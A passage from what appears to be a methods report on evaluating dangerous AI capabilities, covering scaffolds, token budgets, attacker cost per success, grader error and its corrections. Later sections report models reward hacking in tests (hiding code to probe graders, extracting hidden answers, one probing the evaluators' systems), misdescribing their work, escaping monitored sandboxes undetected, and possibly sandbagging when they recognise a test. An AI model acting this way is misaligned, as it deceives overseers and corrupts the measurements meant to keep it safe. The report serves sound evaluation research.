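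One compromise is to choose a small panel of scaffolds in advance, run the model in all of them and report every score. The panel might include a ReAct loop, a scaffold with separate roles and the developer's own coding agent. Readers can then see how much the score varies between scaffolds, and a conclusion is less likely to depend on one scaffold if the scores are similar. Starace argues that adding even one alternative scaffold takes few resources and can show whether a score is fragile.

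Reporting only the best score from a panel would be misleading, because that score is partly due to chance. In the invented example with 40 cyber tasks, running each task once gives a standard error of 5 points. If three scaffolds are equally good, the best of their scores will be about 4 points too high on average. With five scaffolds, it will be about 6 points too high. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best scaffold on practice tasks, or by running the top scaffold again and reporting only the new runs.

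*Harness-Bench* suggests that a winning scaffold's advantage can be small on new tasks. Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then tested it on other tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points, though it increased the share of tasks done perfectly by about 2.6 points.

Evaluators may also want to count the tasks that a model solves in at least one of the scaffolds. This gives the model extra attempts, so the fair comparison is with the same number of attempts in a single scaffold. The invented model scores 30% with one attempt per task and 44% when it needs to succeed only once in three attempts (pass@3). If it solved 18 of the 40 tasks (45%) across three scaffolds, that would be about the same as three attempts in the original one.

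### Recording the tuning effort

Two teams can both say they used their best scaffold even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other a month. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time horizon study and put less work into the rest. Readers need to know about such differences to interpret low scores and comparisons between models.

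The tasks a team uses to tune its scaffold matter as much as the time it spends tuning. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks by studying the agent's failures on the same exercises used for the final score. The agent solved those exercises, so the result still refutes the claim that models could not solve them. But the score probably overstates how well the agent would do on new exercises of equal difficulty.

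In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method. They had strong AI models build scaffolds for weaker ones on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The builders could tune their scaffolds on 195 examples, and the researchers recorded how many times the builders used them. A person then ran each finished scaffold on a hidden test of 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 91%.

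The improvement came largely from moving work from the model into ordinary program code. On one of the four tests, the builders found rules that made the answers easy to work out. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities who see a similar jump should explain which parts of the task the scaffold does. The score then measures the model and scaffold together, and the combined system is still dangerous if an attacker could build the same scaffold.

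In its checklist for elicitation experiments, the AI Security Institute tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the tuning, fix glaring failures, and report what did not work as well as what did. Someone planning a repeat can then try different methods instead of the ones that failed.

For the invented developer, a record of the tuning might read:

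*Two engineers spent three weeks on the scaffold, using 20 practice tasks that are not in the test. They tried 14 versions. The practice score rose from 35% to 55% over the first nine and did not improve after that. They spent two more days adapting the prompts to this model. They ran the final version once on the 40 test tasks.*

An outside team that got a lower score after two days of work would then have little reason to doubt the original result. If it got a higher score after a similar three weeks, that would be stronger evidence against the developer's claim that the model lacks the capability than if the team had needed a year. The record also shows that the developer stopped when its ideas no longer helped. That is better than stopping while the score was still rising, but with only 20 practice tasks, the developer could have missed a modest improvement.

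The scaffold needs an equally exact description, including the full prompts, the software versions and any local repairs. Starace had to modify Inspect so that Gemini could combine web search with other tools, and change Anthropic's software library because of the fault that interrupted runs. Updating either package would erase its repair. Starace published both changes. Without them, Gemini's runs would have stopped with an error for anyone repeating the study with the same versions.

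## Setting the token budget and the number of submissions

Most evaluators end a run when it reaches a set limit on tokens, commands, time or money, and many also limit how many answers the model may submit. A model that fails may have hit one of these limits while it was still making progress. Anyone repeating the evaluation needs to know the limits, but many reports leave them out. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources describing evaluations on the benchmarks they used, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not state the number of submissions.

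### A score is one point on a curve

If evaluators keep transcripts with token counts, they can work out the score at any smaller budget without new runs. A run counts as solved at a budget of t tokens only if the model's first success came within t tokens:

S(t) = (runs whose first success came within t tokens) / (all runs)

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 runs at one hacking task, with a limit of 50 million tokens each. One run succeeds after 5 million tokens, four more after 10 million, seven more after 20 million and three more after 50 million. The success rate is therefore 1% with a limit of 5 million tokens, 5% with 10 million, 12% with 20 million and 15% with 50 million. Two evaluators who chose limits of 10 million and 50 million could correctly report 5% and 15% for the same model.

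*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) plots such curves in dollars for the hacking exercises in Cybench. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4% with a limit of $2.10 per run. Counting only successes that cost $0.80 or less lowers the result from the same runs to 76.1%.

This method assumes that the model would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) points out that someone with a day to work chooses a different strategy from someone with a week, and that a model told its budget might also adjust its strategy. The agents in the Cybench experiment did not know their budgets, so cutting their runs short should give a fair estimate of how they would have performed with smaller ones. An evaluator who tells the model its budget should make separate runs at a few different limits.

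### What larger budgets achieved

The most extensive measurements come from a June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro cover software, FrontierMath mathematics, HealthBench medical conversations, and Humanity's Last Exam expert knowledge in many subjects. They ran each model five times on every task under each of two feedback conditions.

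McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from five models on The Last Ones. These runs had limits of 50 and 100 million tokens, compared with 5 to 30 million for the five main benchmarks. They describe their budgets as ten to a thousand times the usual defaults, although the highest published limits for the two software benchmarks were close to theirs.

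Their scaffold compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens. On the main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer was saved. A separate model ended runs that kept submitting the same answer.

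The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest typical published budget and the study's limit. The last column gives this rise per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
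| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. That seems right for SWE-bench Pro. But TerminalBench scores gained little mainly because the study barely extended the budget, and they were still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath scores. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

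In the study, a curve counts as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, every model's curve flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models flattened early, while the later models generally kept improving. Results for SWE-bench Pro followed no clear pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, no curve flattened before 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six flattened before 5 million.

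These labels can depend on very few runs. With 71 tasks and five runs each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for a curve to count as rising. A curve can also be flat for reasons other than the model's ability. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so a higher token limit could hardly have helped them.

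### Older and newer models

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues compared how many tasks each model could solve in at least two runs, how consistently it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. They left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six remaining benchmarks and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably, and an evaluation with a small token budget can miss both improvements.

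A small token budget reduces performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when a task takes a person twice as long, the smallest number of tokens any model used to solve it is roughly 1.6 to 2 times as large. No model finished The Last Ones, which takes a person 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects time horizons. AISI estimates that the best models' 80% horizon on its narrow cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longer figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. At that ratio, a horizon that appeared to double every four months with 2.5 million tokens would double every two and a half months with 50 million.

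AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress, because without it the latest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do, so these scores are poor evidence that a model falls below a capability threshold.

Larger budgets don't help every model or task. The two open-weight models in the international joint testing exercise gained almost nothing when their limit was doubled. Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on defensive work, which involved investigating security incidents. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget there from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

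### The cyber range result

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

AISI found a similar pattern on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks such as The Last Ones. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

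The 59% is almost certainly a relative increase. The range study came out in March 2026, before Mythos Preview, and the best of the earlier models in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of the 32 steps. An increase of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps, more than Opus 4.6 completed in total. If Opus 4.6 was the model that improved by 59%, it went from about 10 steps to 16, a gain of about 19 percentage points.

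It is less clear whether Mythos Preview had reached its limit. The early checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. McFadyen and colleagues classify the newer checkpoint's performance as flat, with a high number of steps completed but not all of them. Both findings can be right, because the newer checkpoint completed more of the attack and so had less room to improve.

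### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget for one long run or split it across several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. They added less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro.

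Short runs help when a fresh start is useful, but they may end before the model has done enough work on a long task. Newer models generally gained less from them, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on FrontierMath. A report that gives only the total number of tokens therefore isn't enough for a direct replication.

### Feedback on submissions

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 without it. Feedback also helped on SWE-bench Pro, where the gain was 16 points with it and 13 without, but its effect on eventual success was not significant on the other three benchmarks.

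The number of submissions allowed also affects the score. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, models achieved 90% of the gain within three submissions, but on Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13. An outsider who allowed only three would come close to the original score on some benchmarks and fall well short on others.

Feedback makes a test more realistic if a real attacker would get the same signal, as when someone taking over a computer can tell whether it worked. *The "Bubble" of Risk*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that such built-in signals let attackers improve their methods quickly. It estimates that an attacker could raise an agent's success rate on the InterCode hacking exercises by more than 40% with about $36 of computing time. The feedback in AISI's cyber tests follows this logic.

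There may be no quick way to check an answer to a question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In that case, telling the model which answers are wrong gives it information that a real user would lack. A model that knows nothing could even get every four-option multiple-choice question right by trying each option in turn. McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

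Allowing several submissions can inflate scores even when the model gets no feedback, because the evaluator knows which answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

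Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, which tested whether models could work out how 262 compiled programs functioned without seeing the source code. With no safeguards or budget limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the programs on an average attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. On 69 programs, some attempts succeeded and others failed. An attacker who could recognise a correct solution among four attempts would succeed on 99.2% of the programs, while one who picked at random would succeed on 88.0% on average. The study did not test how well anyone could identify the correct solution.

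### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines the expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. OpenAI also recommends reporting this figure. In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in only 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, that came to $224 per success, which many attackers could afford.

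Successful runs usually cost less than failures because they stop when the model reaches the goal, whereas failures often use the whole budget. *Cost per success* can therefore be split into two parts, as *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) does for energy use:

cost per success = (cost of a successful run) + ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a failed run)

If the success rate, p, is 5%, an attacker can expect 19 failures for every success. Suppose tokens in the invented hacking task cost $0.20 per million, so a run that uses all 50 million costs $10. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

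| Token limit | Success rate | Cost of 100 runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 10 million | 5% | $199 | $40 |
| 20 million | 12% | $389 | $32 |
| 50 million | 15% | $917 | $61 |

With a limit of 10 million tokens, successful runs cost $1.80 on average and failures cost $2, so the formula gives $1.80 + 19 × $2 = $39.80. Even an unlucky attacker would not need much money, since 59 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success and cost less than $120. The 5% success rate therefore matters a great deal if the attacker can retry freely and recognise a success.

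Token cost matters less if failure is expensive. If defenders notice every failed attempt and the attacker has to spend $5,000 each time on access to another network, the 19 expected failures would add $95,000 to the cost of a success. The attacker would then do better with the 50-million-token limit, because a 15% success rate means fewer than six expected failures. Irregular makes the same distinction between criminals who try many poorly defended targets and skilled groups that must avoid alerting a particular target.

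In the table, as in AISI and Irregular's own data, cost per success falls and then rises as the token budget grows. A larger budget at first lets more runs succeed, but later it mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Cost per success in the example is lowest at a limit of 20 million tokens, but an evaluator who stopped there would miss the higher success rate at 50 million.

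Published costs are not always calculated the same way. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.45 per solved challenge for DeepSeek v4 Flash at the higher limit, but they divide the total cost of three rounds of runs by the average number of challenges solved per round. Under Irregular's definition, the cost would be about $0.48. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars.

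If a model never succeeds, the formula gives an infinite cost, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) notes for a similar measure. The evaluator can still set a lower bound. After many runs with no successes, the true success rate is below about three divided by the number of runs, with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is probably more than a third of what the evaluator spent. That bound is $3,000 after spending $9,000 without a success, but only $10 after spending $30.

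### Reporting a score that was still rising

Before reporting a score, an evaluator should compare it with the score at half the budget. If the score was still rising in the second half, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound for that scaffold and budget, as OpenAI recommends, and publish the curve of score against budget. Such a score can support a claim that the model lacks the capability only if the budget already exceeds what the relevant attackers could spend, or if the score is far enough below the threshold to leave room for further gains.

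In the invented example, the last doubling of the budget added three points. If that continued, the success rate would reach 30% only after five more doublings, at 1.6 billion tokens and up to $320 per run. Three late successes are too few for a reliable forecast, but the calculation shows what kind of attacker the claim would have to exclude. The report might read:

*The model succeeded in 15 of 100 runs with up to 50 million tokens each (95% interval: 9% to 23%). It learned when it had completed the task but received no other feedback. Three successes came after the first 25 million tokens, so its success rate was still rising. We did not test larger budgets, and 15% should not be read as the most the model can achieve.*

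## Grading the runs

To calculate success rates and costs per success, evaluators need to know which runs succeeded. But a grader can be wrong often enough to double a low score. Evaluators also have to decide how to handle runs in which the model cheated, refused, faced a broken task or may not have tried its best.

### Programs, experts and models as graders

A program can grade a task if success produces a result it can check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the program compares the text the model submits with the hidden flag. Many biology and chemistry tests require an explanation or a plan, which can be correct in many wordings. To grade these answers, evaluators need experts or a language model that follows a rubric (a list of the criteria an answer must meet for each score).

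| Test | Usual grader | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | A program that compares the answer with the flag | The model gets the flag by a forbidden route |
| METR's software tasks | Scoring code, then people who review suspicious runs | The code rejects a correct answer because of its format, or accepts a trick |
| Multiple-choice biology questions | An answer key | The model guesses correctly, or the key is wrong |
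| Open-ended questions about laboratory work | Experts, or a model with a rubric | Graders interpret the rubric differently |
| Anthropic's expert assessment of Mythos 5.1 | Specialists who worked with the model | The specialists are few and set the model different problems |

A program grades the same work the same way every time, but it often measures something narrower than what matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards testing skills that are easy to score. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring.

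Model graders can grade large numbers of open-ended answers, but they may grade the same answer differently the second time. They are also as hard to preserve as the models they grade. If a developer updates or withdraws the grading model, nobody can repeat the evaluation with the same grader, even if the tested model is still available.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Evaluators usually check expert or model graders by having two graders score the same answers independently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a model's grades with human grades on a representative sample, and under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, they should also report the results of such comparisons. But the percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading when most answers fail.

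Suppose two experts each grade the same 100 answers about laboratory work:

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 5 | 5 |
| First expert fails | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds good. But each expert passes only 10% of the answers, so they would agree on most of them even if they graded at random. The chance that both would pass an answer is 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and the chance that both would fail it is 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieve:

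κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each expert had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80.

Both experts would report a score of 10%, even though each rejected half of the answers the other passed. Two teams can therefore publish the same score but disagree about which answers were dangerous.

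Kappa is imprecise when few answers pass. With these 100 answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. A larger sample would narrow this interval. Adding answers near the border between pass and fail would also help, but the evaluator would then have to correct for the unrepresentative sample when calculating kappa.

Graders can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two experts with similar training may both reject a workable method that neither has seen, and two copies of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes. A low kappa shows that at least one grader is often wrong or that the rubric is too vague to have a single correct reading.

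### How grader errors distort low scores

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its false positive rate is the share of real failures that it passes by mistake. If p is the true success rate, the observed rate is

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would report

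0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%

The score is almost twice as high as it should be, because the grader has many more failures than successes to make mistakes about. The same grader does much less damage to higher scores:

| True success rate | Observed rate | Share of passes that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 60% | 56% | 4% |

At a true rate of 30%, the two kinds of error almost cancel out, so a score can be about right even when the grader has misjudged many individual answers.

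These errors also make progress look smaller than it is. If a new model doubles the true rate from 5% to 10%, the observed rate rises only from 9.25% to 13.5%, an increase of 46%.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

p = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

The grader's error rates are hard to measure precisely enough for this correction. Suppose experts checked the grader on 100 known failures and it passed five. The 95% Wilson interval for its false positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The corrected success rate would be about 8% at the lower end and negative at the upper end, so the data would be compatible with a model that never succeeds. The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes as often on the new model's answers as on the answers used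 to check it. That could be false if the new model writes more convincing wrong answers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a related method called prediction-powered inference. A model grades every answer, experts also grade a random sample, and the evaluator corrects the overall score by the average difference between the two sets of grades in that sample. This works well only if the model grader is accurate enough for the score being measured. If experts graded 200 of 1,000 answers, the corrected score from the grader in the example would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The experts' 200 grades alone would give a standard error of 1.5 points, so the model's grades would add nothing. If the grader's false positive rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the corrected score's standard error would fall to 0.9 points.

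When successes are rare, it may be better for experts to read every answer that the model grader passes. Out of 1,000 answers with a true success rate of 5%, the grader would pass about 93. If the experts judged these correctly, they would reject about 48 and keep 45, for a score of 4.5%. This is slightly too low because the grader missed five real successes, but it is much closer to the true rate than the grader's 9.25%. The experts would also read fewer than half as many answers as in the sample of 200.

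### Shortcuts that look like successes

A program that checks answers perfectly can still pass a run that should not count. METR runs each task six times, then looks for reward hacking in the runs using language models, keyword searches and checks by its own staff. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

These decisions cut METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by more than half. According to OpenAI, the estimate was initially about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and when METR stopped counting them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for recent models, the difference equals almost five months of progress.

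The effect was even greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. Using its usual ReAct scaffold, METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

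| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and development, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI.

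Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks properly when it could also cheat. This may be lower than the rate at which it is able to solve them properly, because a model that finds a shortcut may not go on to try the harder method. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated avoids that problem but can bias the sample, since models may cheat more on tasks they find difficult.

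The best solution is to block the shortcut and rerun the tasks. In Cursor's test of Opus 4.8 Max, counting the runs with looked-up fixes as failures would have given a score of about 32%, but the model scored 73% after Cursor restricted access to the fixes.

How a team grades shortcuts can also decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold. In the earlier invented example, an outside team got a model to solve 24 of 40 cyber tasks, above the developer's threshold of 50%. If six of those successes had been shortcuts, the score would be 60% if the team counted them as successes, 45% if it counted them as failures and 53% if it discarded them.

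Finding the shortcuts is a grading problem in itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language model that searched the transcripts of cyber tests for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known cases of cheating it missed. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the results for 475 runs per model:

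| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The check on known cases could not measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that people had also overlooked. But if the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs, almost 2 percentage points of each rate would be false alarms.

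The rates also depend on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model in METR's ReAct tests, but in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4's rate was 1.5 points higher than Sol's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evaluators can't assume that a model that rarely cheats in one set of tests will rarely cheat in another.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected the results.

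A model's description of its work can mislead human reviewers too. After skimming some runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). A closer look showed that Claude Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. Reviewers therefore need to examine what the model did as well as how it described its work.

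### Broken tasks and refusals

Some failures are weak evidence about the model's ability because the task was impossible. The causes OpenAI lists are missing files, unreliable tools, ambiguous instructions and scoring rules that require details the task never mentioned. If four of the 40 tasks in the invented example were impossible, excluding them would raise the model's score from 30% (12 of 40) to 33% (12 of 36).

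Which transcripts reviewers read can bias their corrections. Reviewers who read only failures will find broken tasks and correct answers that the grader rejected, so their corrections will mostly raise the score, while those who read only successes will find shortcuts and mostly lower it. The review should cover both, and if a task is broken, the evaluator should remove or repair it for every model, including those that passed it.

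AISI misconfigured one cyber task so that nobody could solve it. The model tried persistently to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. The score would have been zero with or without the attempt, so a reader who saw only the score would have missed the most worrying behaviour in the run.

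Refusals cause a different problem, because the model may have been capable of the task it declined. Evaluators can search for common refusal phrases, but this can miss less obvious refusals, such as deliberately vague answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends reading transcripts as well.

A recent AISI experiment shows how much refusals can affect a result. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandboxes without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs even though AISI tested a version without safeguards. If the model refused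 equally often in the weakest sandboxes, it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45).

The 45% figure is closer to what a user might achieve after getting around the refusals, while 16% is the result when the researchers simply asked. Neither measures ability perfectly, because the model may have refused the harder or more clearly harmful attempts more often. A fair comparison with earlier models also requires their refusal rates.

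### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

The transcript of a model that sandbags can look like that of a model that lacks the ability. Evaluators therefore check whether a model's score changes when it has a reason to do badly.

Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 such a reason in the test described earlier. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a separate test of strategic deception. But it also reports that the model seemed to suspect an alignment evaluation in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the control condition.

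This suspicion weakens the result, because a model that recognised a test for sandbagging could avoid detection by answering correctly. The contrast with the control condition also suggests that the threat made the model suspect a test. However, GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly, so it must also have done well in most of the 48% of samples that showed no clear suspicion, which is some evidence against sandbagging on these questions. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, and this weakens that evidence.

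Newer models appear to think about testing more often. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, the report found that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

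These percentages are not comparable because each uses a different definition. The 96% covers every run in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility, whatever it concluded. Apollo's 52% covers samples with at least moderate signs that GPT-5.5 suspected a particular kind of test. Anthropic's 43% for Mythos 5.2, as cheema explains, covers only transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice. The same behaviour can therefore produce a high rate on one measure and a much lower rate on another.

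Reading the model's reasoning may also become less useful as a check. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more thinking without writing it down could decide to underperform without leaving a record, although the experiment did not test this.

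*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in them. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong.

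peralice found a large effect with a single sentence. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. The result may still fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the sentence mentions not only a test but also what the test measures.

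Both experiments concern safe or honest behaviour, not the ability to do something dangerous. Ivanov quotes a finding closer to dangerous capability evaluations. Testers added fake labels to some of GPT-5's tasks, and the model refused more often when a task was labelled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. A file name or a comment left in the sandbox could therefore lower a capability score, and someone who read only the final answers would probably not find out why.

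Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to use elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of sandbagging and to include safety margins for uncertainty in their risk assessments. Experts can estimate a grader's false positive rate by checking its decisions, but a margin for sandbagging is hard to calculate because nobody has an independent record of what a model could have done if it had tried harder.

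### Why a repeat can give the same wrong score

A direct replication uses the same grader as the original, so it repeats the grader's mistakes. If the true success rate is 5% and the grader's errors raise it to 9.25%, a second team will get about 9.25% too. More runs make the result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong rate. With 100 independent runs, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% interval would usually include the true rate. With 10,000 runs, the interval would be about 8.7% to 9.8%, which excludes 5%.

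The same could have happened with GPT-5.4. A second team that used METR's tasks and scoring code but did not look for reward hacking would probably also have measured a time horizon of about 13 hours.

Different graders can find such errors in the original transcripts without new runs. To keep the check independent, the new graders should not see the original grades. They should read all the successes, if there are few, and a random sample of the failures. A third person can settle any disagreements between the new and original graders, and the team can then recalculate the score.

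Other errors require new runs. The transcript of a run that ended in a shortcut rarely shows whether the model could have solved the task properly, so the second team has to remove the shortcut and rerun the task. To find out whether a label or phrase affected the model, the team has to remove it and keep everything else the same. If the score rises, the original score understated what the model can do. If the score stays the same, the label or phrase probably made little difference, but the model may have recognised the test in some other way.

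## Fixing the analysis before the results are known

Two teams can agree about every run and still publish different results, because the grades leave several decisions open. In the invented example with 40 cyber tasks, the model solved 12 and the developer's threshold was 50%. Suppose the transcripts show that four of the 28 failures came from impossible tasks and that the model refused to attempt another 16. The developer could make a case for any of these scores:

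| Tasks left out | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 30% |
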